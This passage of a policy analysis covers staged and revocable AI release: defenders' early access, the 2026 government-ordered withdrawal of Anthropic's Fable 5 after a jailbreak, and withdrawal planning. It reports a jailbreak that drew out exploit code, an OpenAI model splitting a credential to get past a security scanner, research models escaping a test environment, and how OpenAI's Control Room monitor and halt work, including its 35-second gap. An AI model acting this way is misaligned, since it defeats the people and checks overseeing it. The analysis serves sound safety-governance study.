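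Early access helps defenders only if they install their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the general release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at rate λ (now a different rate from the arrival of disasters), and the period of early access lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With λ = 0.95, μ = 2 and a six-month window, this is 0.678 × 0.771, or about 52%. A rate of 2 means that defenders take six months on average. Commey's baseline rate for defenders is 2.5, which gives about 60%. The table shows the results if defenders work twice as fast or have more time.

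| Length of early access | Defenders take 6 months on average | Defenders take 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 26% | 45% |
| 3 months | 35% | 57% |
| 6 months | 52% | 74% |
| 12 months | 64% | 80% |
| No limit | 68% | 81% |

Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance from 52% to 74%, but doubling the length of early access raises it only to 64%. Paying to help maintainers test and install repairs may therefore do more than adding months of early access.

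The attackers' rate is the hardest number to find. Commey reports an estimate by AISI, the UK government's AI testing institute, that in hacking tests leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers got substitutes after five and a half months on average, the 52% would fall to about 42%. But the age gap between comparable models is only a rough guide to how long a particular attacker has to wait.

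### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5, April to June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general use because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as an example of the trial in their theory. But the programme also gave defenders early access, which calls for different participants than a trial does. A provider that wants important software repaired needs the people who maintain it, but those people can't show the provider how criminals would use the model.

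Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The US government ordered it suspended three days later, though not because the staged release had reached a planned test.

About two months of early access would give a 26% chance of success at the rates in the table's first column. This probably understates what Glasswing could achieve, because Fable 5 gave attackers less than the defenders had received. Anthropic kept the weights and restricted the hacking functions. Epoch AI's review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put the model's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of trend. If attackers had to wait for a rival to catch up, defenders had several more months after June.

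That time helps only if defenders use it to get patches installed. Commey points out that a patch protects nobody until maintainers have checked it and users have installed it. A provider should therefore judge early access by how many patches have been installed rather than how many flaws have been reported.

### Revocable steps first, irrevocable steps last

A provider that hosts a model first and publishes the weights later can get most of the benefit of learning from use without making an irrevocable decision. Suppose people would get 20% more benefit from published weights than from a hosted model, so b is 1.2 instead of 1. With the other numbers unchanged, immediate publication is worth 0.855. Hosting the model for one period and then publishing only if it proves harmless is worth about 0.96, even with the recoverable share of 0.62 from the earlier example. Immediate publication is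 better only if published weights bring at least 29% more benefit than a hosted model.

This calculation assumes that hosted use reveals the harm that published weights would do. Often it doesn't, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Months of safe hosted use therefore can't replace tests on a copy of the model retrained for misuse.

The following order applies these points to a model that its developer may eventually want to publish.

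| Step | Who has access | Test for going further | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | Staff and hired testers | Dangerous abilities stay below a level set in advance, or hosted safeguards hold against strong attacks | Keep the model inside |
| Early hosted access | Selected defenders | They have installed the most important repairs | Extend early access or withdraw it |
| General hosted access, with a cap and riskier functions closed | A growing number of users | Monitors catch a set share of planted misuse, real misuse stays below a limit, and a practice cut-off works | Lower the cap, close a function or withdraw the model |
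| Published weights | Anyone | The harm from a retrained copy would be acceptable in total, not only compared with rival models | Keep the model hosted |

Chip sales can follow the same principle. A government unsure about a foreign customer could first let it rent computing power on short contracts, then approve purchases in batches. The government would learn less than the operator of a hosted model does, but it could stop approving purchases after any batch.

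The provider should write down each test before the step begins and say who will judge the result. Otherwise it can redefine success once customers are waiting. *Real Option AI* predicts that companies will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release, which is when outsiders most need them. Nobody has yet shown that companies behave this way, but a fixed date for publishing test results would guard against it.

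Each step towards wider access should depend on test results rather than a fixed schedule. Commey would tie early access to milestones such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, and would reconsider the decision when a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply or defenders fail to install what they promised. A comparable foreign model can justify a faster release, because withholding access then delays attackers less. It doesn't justify skipping the test for published weights, since casual attackers may still be unable to use the foreign model, and the developer can't withdraw its own weights once they are published.

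## Withdrawing a model and restoring it: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after it became available. Anthropic took the model offline within hours and restored it 19 days later. In the meantime, the company and the government argued over how dangerous it was and what would make it safe enough.

### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

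Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports Sacks's account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

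At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, online.

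Two weeks of daily talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, but Fable 5 remained unavailable (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

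### The licence letter

A US agency that wants to regulate something new usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which takes months. Under export control law, however, BIS, a Commerce Department bureau, can privately inform a company by letter that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that this was the first time anyone had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

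A letter also needs fewer officials to agree. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences (S&P Global, 2026). The procedure suits an emergency, but it lets one department withdraw a product worldwide without publishing its evidence or setting a date to reconsider.

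The legal basis was unusual too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on exports for use by the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter applied it to everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, and to every organisation not incorporated in the United States, such as a Norwegian hospital. The other provision, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

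In a letter of 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked what military intelligence use the department had found (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the act's procedure for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it controls an emerging technology.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The department can require a licence only for exports, which include some transfers to foreigners inside the United States. It is unclear what, if anything, the operator of a hosted model exports when the model answers a question.

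The model's weights are the easiest case. Sending them abroad would be an export of technology, but Fable 5's users never receive them. A control on the weights alone would have mainly affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

An individual answer could also qualify as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for building certain hacking tools might need a licence. But the June letter named the two models, not any type of answer, and most requests to a model don't involve controlled items.

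To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government probably has to treat access as an export. BIS had for years taken the opposite view of cloud computing. For foreigners inside the United States, the test for an export is whether someone has released technology or source code to them. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. Using Fable 5 doesn't reveal its weights or code.

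The government's best reply is that Chinese companies have trained their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation, so the answers do reveal something about how to build a similar model. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison works well for someone who asks a few questions, but it is less convincing for a company that collects 151 million exchanges, as Alibaba did.

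The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later. The Remote Access Security Act would give the government a firmer legal basis for such an order if it became law. Despite the current legal doubts, an operator has to comply first and argue in court afterwards, because the penalties apply as soon as the letter arrives.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

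Anthropic shut out Americans as well because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An operator can estimate where a request comes from, but a block based on location would have cut off an American working in Paris and admitted a French tourist in Chicago.

Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that such an order can also cover internal tools and automated agents that send requests to the model. Thousands of employees may use a tool that connects through one account, and only their employer can find out their nationalities. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one foreigner in 1,000 would have left Anthropic with 100,000 violations if 100 million foreigners had tried to use the model.

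Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to stop everyone from using Fable 5 and knew the order would do so. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems had stronger defences. This supports Transformer's reading, because users' nationality hardly matters to that goal.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by listing organisations instead of sorting individuals. Every employee of a listed organisation could use Mythos 5, whatever their nationality. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, because it had few users and Anthropic already knew who they were.

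An operator could prepare such a list and ask the government to accept it before the list is needed. In June, defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access for two weeks or more, although nobody had accused them of anything. Some worked for allied governments. The former Trump adviser Dean Ball, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, found it baffling that the administration would cut them off while loosening controls on chip sales to China.

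### How much evidence a shutdown needs

Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic agreed that the jailbreak existed but disputed almost everything else. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company said it had received only verbal evidence. It described the technique as asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws, which programmers do every day.

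Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. All the models it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it is specific enough for anyone with Amazon's report to check.

The tests still don't prove that Fable 5 was safe. They cover one technique, and the government may have feared that a worse jailbreak might follow. Finding one within days was some evidence of that. Fable 5 has the same underlying hacking ability as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour, though nobody had done so by the end of June.

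The more benefit a shutdown would interrupt, the stronger the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose a model provides 1 unit of benefit per day, and a newly reported jailbreak has probability s of being serious. A serious jailbreak does 5 units of harm per day until the operator acts. A complete shutdown is then worthwhile if s is above 20%, because the expected harm of 5s per day exceeds the benefit of 1.

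Now suppose that users can switch to an older model that gives them 80% of the benefit. They then lose only 0.2 per day during the shutdown, so a 4% chance of serious harm justifies it. But if attackers can also do 80% of the harm with the older model, the shutdown prevents only 1 of the 5 units of harm, and the threshold returns to 20%. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 mattered because withdrawing Fable 5 achieved little if people could do the same damage with a model that stayed online.

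The operator may have a less drastic option. If disabling the model's computer security functions would prevent all the harm and sacrifice 10% of the benefit, a 2% chance of harm is enough to justify it. Amazon's report could therefore have justified a quick, narrow restriction while Anthropic and the government investigated. Only much stronger evidence, or the operator's refusal to do anything less, could have justified a worldwide shutdown. Sacks says Anthropic did refuse. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its two statements.

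According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that summary is fair, the testing did not confirm the government's original alarm.

### Reactions to the order

Most outside critics objected more to how the government used its power than to the power itself. Transformer said that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it called this decision entirely arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was more willing to accept the action itself. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), it concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress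 to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

Critics also suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had been fighting the company in court over the department's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Ball could not tell whether the government was targeting Anthropic or was just extreme about national security, and called the move "simply cartoonish", as Steptoe reports. But the government also put pressure on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 approved organisations on 26 June, and waited until July for permission to launch it widely.

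Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power of this kind two days before the letter arrived. His version would have relied on assessments by outside experts and included protection against arbitrary decisions. Without those, people had little except the two sides' reputations to judge whether the order was about safety.

### The conditions of return

Lutnick's letter lifting the controls listed three commitments from Anthropic, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

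Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Steptoe's columnist, a lawyer who had already struggled to get Fable 5 to answer routine questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier" after its return.

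A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and hundreds of blocked requests should get an account closed. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. A useful test should therefore measure both the share of single requests the classifier blocks and what a determined attacker obtains before the operator notices.

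Only the classifier addressed the reported jailbreak directly. Anthropic's other promises included early government access to future models, faster sharing of information, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these may make later releases safer, but none made Fable 5 safer on 1 July. When a government has no published test for restoring access, it can use the withdrawal to bargain for other things. Kessler seemed comfortable with this. He told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the supposedly voluntary process for sharing models before release.

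### Planning a withdrawal in advance

Three years earlier, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) had described most of what was missing. It adapted the way computer security teams respond to incidents so that AI companies could prepare for discovering that a model already in use was dangerous. It listed measures of increasing severity: blocking particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing some of its abilities, forbidding some applications, and shutting it down. It did not cover models with published weights.

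They also warned that withdrawing a model would get harder as more people came to depend on it. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses relied on either. Fable 5 also lasted three days, but Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

A plan should begin with a trigger, a finding that requires the operator to act. Anthropic has proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. By Anthropic's account, the reported jailbreak would score low on the first point. The government might have scored it higher, but with a shared scale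 the two sides would at least have known what they disagreed about.

The operator then needs evidence that others can check, including the exact prompts, the model's answers and other models' answers to the same prompts. The operator's own records may also help. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to study jailbreaks, so it can search for earlier uses of a newly discovered technique. If many people have already used the technique for attacks, there is less reason to wait for further tests.

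Someone must also have the authority to act at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a permanent security team with clear responsibility for the decision, and Anthropic is now setting up a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock. A government that can order a withdrawal needs to assign responsibility just as clearly, so that an operator that wants to contest a finding knows which office made it. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he said that this was CAISI's job.

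The plan can then match the measure to the finding, as in this example.

| What the operator has learned | Immediate measure | Condition for restoring access |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak adds nothing to what other available models can do | Improve the classifier and keep the model running | None |
| A jailbreak unlocks one dangerous ability | Send all requests of that kind to an older model, except those from vetted organisations | The new safeguard withstands a set number of persistent attempts |
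| A jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous abilities | Withdraw the model from general use, but let vetted organisations with secure accounts keep it | Outside testers fail to unlock the abilities again within a set time |
| Someone is using a jailbreak for a severe attack, and the operator can't tell who else has it | Withdraw the model from everyone | The same test, followed by a return in steps |

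Vetted organisations need secure accounts. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that considers keeping its model available to trusted customers during an emergency, but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model.

In an emergency, the operator can at least tell customers at once what has stopped, which model they can use instead and when they will hear more. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that might call the suspended models, redirect it and record what they had done. It warned that a replacement might first need approval under a company's own testing rules or its promises to clients. The operator can therefore also encourage customers to approve a fallback model in advance, which would let them switch in minutes rather than the weeks they may need if they start looking after the cut-off.

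### Testing a model before it returns

A smaller withdrawal at OpenAI illustrates one possible test for restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for long periods. The model repeatedly got around restrictions while a limited group of staff was using it. In one case, a security scanner would have blocked a login credential the model needed, so the model split it into two disguised pieces and put them together later.

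OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. Then it recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored access to a limited group and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

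OpenAI's procedure was better than the one used to restore Fable 5 in one respect, because its test was based directly on the failures that had caused the withdrawal. But OpenAI designed, ran and graded the test itself, and didn't publish a passing score. It also had only its own staff to satisfy. When paying customers are waiting, an outside tester such as CAISI should judge the result by a standard that both sides agreed to in advance.

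### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI described in *Control Room* a system for stopping its models much faster than either company had managed in these cases. The system tracks every job that runs a model for research, including training and testing, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the research model's reasoning and actions. If it finds something dangerous, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the servers check whether it still has permission and refuse. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with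 it, the servers refuse all the requests it covers.

The check takes place on the servers, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. OpenAI had reason to want such a check after two incidents in 2026. In July, one of its research models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, another found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in the September case monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

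If the staff spent most of those two and a half hours working out what was happening, Control Room would have saved little time. OpenAI has a separate rule that stops a run if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

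AI agents can take many actions in the 35 seconds before the halt is complete. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 more actions in that time. For this reason, OpenAI also keeps frontier training disconnected from the internet, so that most of those actions can't affect anyone outside.

Control Room covers only research jobs. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing models from customers, and copying the research system directly for customers would be unwise. A control system failure that stops all research loses the company some working time, but one that cuts off every customer could deprive hospitals and emergency services of tools they are using at that moment. For them, the safer default may be an automatic switch to an older model whose risks the operator already knows.

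An operator could rehearse a withdrawal by cutting off volunteer customers' access to a model without telling them the exact hour. It should record how long its staff take to decide, whether any requests still get through a partner's cloud, and how many customers' tools keep working on the fallback model. It should also practise restoring access. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own services on 1 July, it could promise customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that it would reconnect them as quickly as possible.

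## What revocable access costs the people who rely on it

A provider's power to end access is a risk to everyone who builds on that access. A hospital that connects a hosted model to its records has to write instructions, train staff and test the results, and it loses much of that work if the provider withdraws the model. The calculations so far treated the benefit of access as fixed, but people who fear losing a model may invest less in using it and so benefit less.

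### The hold-up problem

Suppose an insurer would have to spend $1 million adapting its claims software to one hosted model, and would then save $1.6 million before the provider's fee. Once the insurer has spent the $1 million, which it can't recover, the provider could threaten to close the account unless the insurer pays more. If the two companies split the savings evenly, the insurer gets $0.8 million and is $0.2 million worse off than if it had done nothing. An insurer that foresees this won't adapt its software, and the two companies together miss a gain of $0.6 million.

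Economists call this the hold-up problem. The customer's fear of the threat is enough to prevent the investment, even if the provider never makes it. A provider can therefore gain by giving up some of its power. If it promises in advance to charge $0.3 million and keep the account open, each company gains $0.3 million.

A provider could promise not to end service for commercial reasons, while keeping the right to stop harmful use. Without that exception, the promise would also protect a customer that turned out to be dangerous. Such a promise would have protected Windsurf when Anthropic cut back its access to Claude for commercial reasons. The provider could make the promise credible by agreeing to pay the customer's switching costs if it broke its word. An outsider would have to judge what counts as harmful, because otherwise the provider could call any unwanted customer dangerous.

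Customers also become dependent on developers that make no threats. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model of a company that builds a product on one developer's AI model and gradually learns how to get the best from it. Some of this knowledge is useless with any other AI model, so switching becomes more expensive over time. A developer may charge a low fee at first because it expects to earn more later, once switching has become too expensive for the customer. Xu and colleagues advise customers to work out how much of their expertise would carry over to another AI model. Their analysis doesn't include cut-offs, but a customer who is cut off loses the use of whatever expertise doesn't carry over.

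Users' fear of losing access can change which access route is best. In the two-period calculation, with a recoverable share of 0.62, hosting a model immediately was worth 0.807 and publishing its weights immediately was worth 0.475. If fear of building on the hosted model reduced users' benefit from it by 18%, and the harm stayed the same, hosting would be worth no more than publishing.

### Building on a hosted model with a 5% yearly chance of cut-off

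Suppose a company wants to automate its customer service. A hosted model would be worth $100,000 a year to it after fees. A weaker model run on the company's own computers would be worth $95,000 a year after the cost of equipment and staff. If nobody could cut the company off, it would choose the hosted model.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the provider or a government ends access without warning. The company would then lose six months of service, worth $50,000, and spend $80,000 adapting another supplier's model. The expected loss is 5% of $130,000, or $6,500 a year, which makes the local model the better choice.

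| Choice | Yearly value without cut-offs | Expected yearly cost of cut-offs and preparation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no warning | $100,000 | $6,500 | $93,500 |
| Local model | $95,000 | None | $95,000 |
| Hosted model, six months' notice | $100,000 | $4,000 | $96,000 |
| Hosted model, tested fallback | $100,000 | $3,000 | $97,000 |

With six months' notice, the company can adapt the replacement while the old model is still running, so it loses only the $80,000. In the last row, the company spends $2,000 a year keeping a second supplier's model ready, and a cut-off then costs it $20,000.

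The hosted model that can be cut off without warning is the better choice only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is below about 3.8%. Few customers could tell a 3% risk from a 5% one, so they have to rely largely on what the provider promises. In this example, a provider that promises six months' notice would win the customer back, and could charge almost $1,000 a year more for that promise.

### Customers after the June 2026 shutdown

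The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed customers that they could lose a model through no fault of their own or the provider's. In *Total Recall*, a guide for business readers, the advisory firm Forrester said that depending on a single leading model was now a risk to a company's continuity. It recommended software that can send work to models from different suppliers, with fallback models tested in advance. Companies should also ask their software suppliers which models they use, since a company can lose a tool when a model it didn't know the tool used is withdrawn.

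Forrester advised against simply moving to a European or Chinese provider, which would replace one government's control with another's. It suggested keeping foreign models as a backup and running some models locally. This is reasonable, because a fallback is useful only if an order that stops the main model is unlikely to stop the fallback too. In June an older Claude model would have been enough, since the order covered only the two newest. If the order had covered American models more broadly, users would have needed a foreign or local one.

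Forrester thought the shutdown probably did little damage to most businesses, because the models were so new that few had built anything important on them. A later withdrawal could be much worse. Forrester also warned that the law might forbid a provider to give notice, so even a contract that promises six months' notice may not help against a government order.

Forrester pointed out that the nationality checks Anthropic lacked in June would also take some privacy from all users, because employers would have to collect their staff's citizenship details and decide who may see them.

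In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) objected that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. He pointed out that this uncertainty affects businesses around the world that rely on the models as well as the companies that make them.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

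On 24 July 2026, about three weeks after Fable 5 returned, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued for open weights in an open letter. As Xu and colleagues summarise it, the coalition said that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and let customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge and abilities they build.

Companies that fear losing access to a model have good reason to want their own copy of its weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so a company with a copy can keep using the model for as long as it has machines to run it. Many people build on such copies. Xu and colleagues cite a Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

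The claim about lock-in is only partly true. A company that has spent two years adapting Qwen may have to relearn much of what it knows if it switches models, even though it got Qwen for free. The company also has no right to the next version. Meta published its Llama weights through 2025, but offered its 2026 model Muse Spark only through its own apps and an API. Some of the letter's supporters have a commercial interest too, since cloud companies can charge for running open models, as Alibaba does with Qwen.

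If a government required openness, as the letter advises, customers might not benefit. In Xu and colleagues' model, the developer sometimes charges a low fee because it hopes to keep the customer. If a rule forces the developer to disclose enough for the customer to leave easily, the developer may raise its fee while it still can, and the customer then invests less in adapting the AI model. The loss can exceed what customers later gain from easier switching. This result depends on customers' expertise being hard to transfer, and it can disappear if they can take that expertise with them.

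### The Pentagon's removal of Claude, March to October 2026

The US Defense Department had built Claude into its classified systems, including the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use, and on 26 February Anthropic refused.

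Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September. About a week later Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said the department had moved about 90% of the work in its classified systems to other models. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) quotes him calling it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whoever made it. The department now uses models from several companies.

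The BBC reported on 5 October that the US defence department had stopped using Claude. Removal took longer than planned because so many systems contained it, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean article that cites the BBC. The department needed about seven months, even though it had enormous resources and strongly wanted to stop using Claude.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success, though other leading models plausibly did the work equally well. One official told Vincent that Claude did in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the difference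 on the government's platform, which doesn't let staff build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of how losing Claude affected users.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. Her *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026) found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government and had no articulable basis to believe the company would sabotage its model. Days before the first measures, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

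The appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

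The hold-up problem affected both sides in this dispute. The department had invested in a model whose supplier could refuse some uses, and Anthropic had a large customer that could punish it by means outside their contract. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the military to choose a supplier whose terms it accepts, but it doesn't justify barring military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling forbids such a ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that her order leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

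### Limiting the misuse of a cut-off

A government that can order a provider to stop serving people can use that power to reward supporters and punish critics. Londoño fears this most where officials can invoke a broad law, such as export control, without having to publish their reasons. A provider has a similar power over its customers, although they may be able to switch to a competitor. Governments and providers both gain power as people depend more on a few models.

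The Pentagon case only partly supports the view that courts can stop abuses. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic went to court on 9 March, and on 8 April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, when most of the replacement was already complete. If the full court now rules for Anthropic, the company will lose the damaging label but probably not regain its place in the department's systems. To protect users, a court would have to review the evidence within days and be able to restore access while the case continues.

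Published criteria would let customers see which models and uses were at risk before any dispute begins. Londoño wants Congress to require public reasons and a chance to appeal. Some of the evidence may be secret, but officials could still publish the test they applied and show the evidence to a judge.

Having several suppliers, as Michael now recommends for the military, reduces what any one of them can demand. But keeping a second model ready costs money, and it may not help against a government that has power over all the suppliers.

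Guaranteed notice suits commercial disputes best. The Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to replace Claude, and expected Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months while it barred contractors from using the company. Anthropic complains in its request for a rehearing that it did not get the notice and chance to respond that Congress required before the designation (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). A contract could promise notice except in emergencies, and a quick review after an emergency cut-off.

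### Chinese models in American companies

An organisation can find it hard to stop using a model it has adopted, even if nobody can cut off its access. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees warned that American companies are becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Alibaba therefore can't cut Airbnb off by closing an account, and an American ban is a greater risk to Airbnb than a Chinese cut-off.

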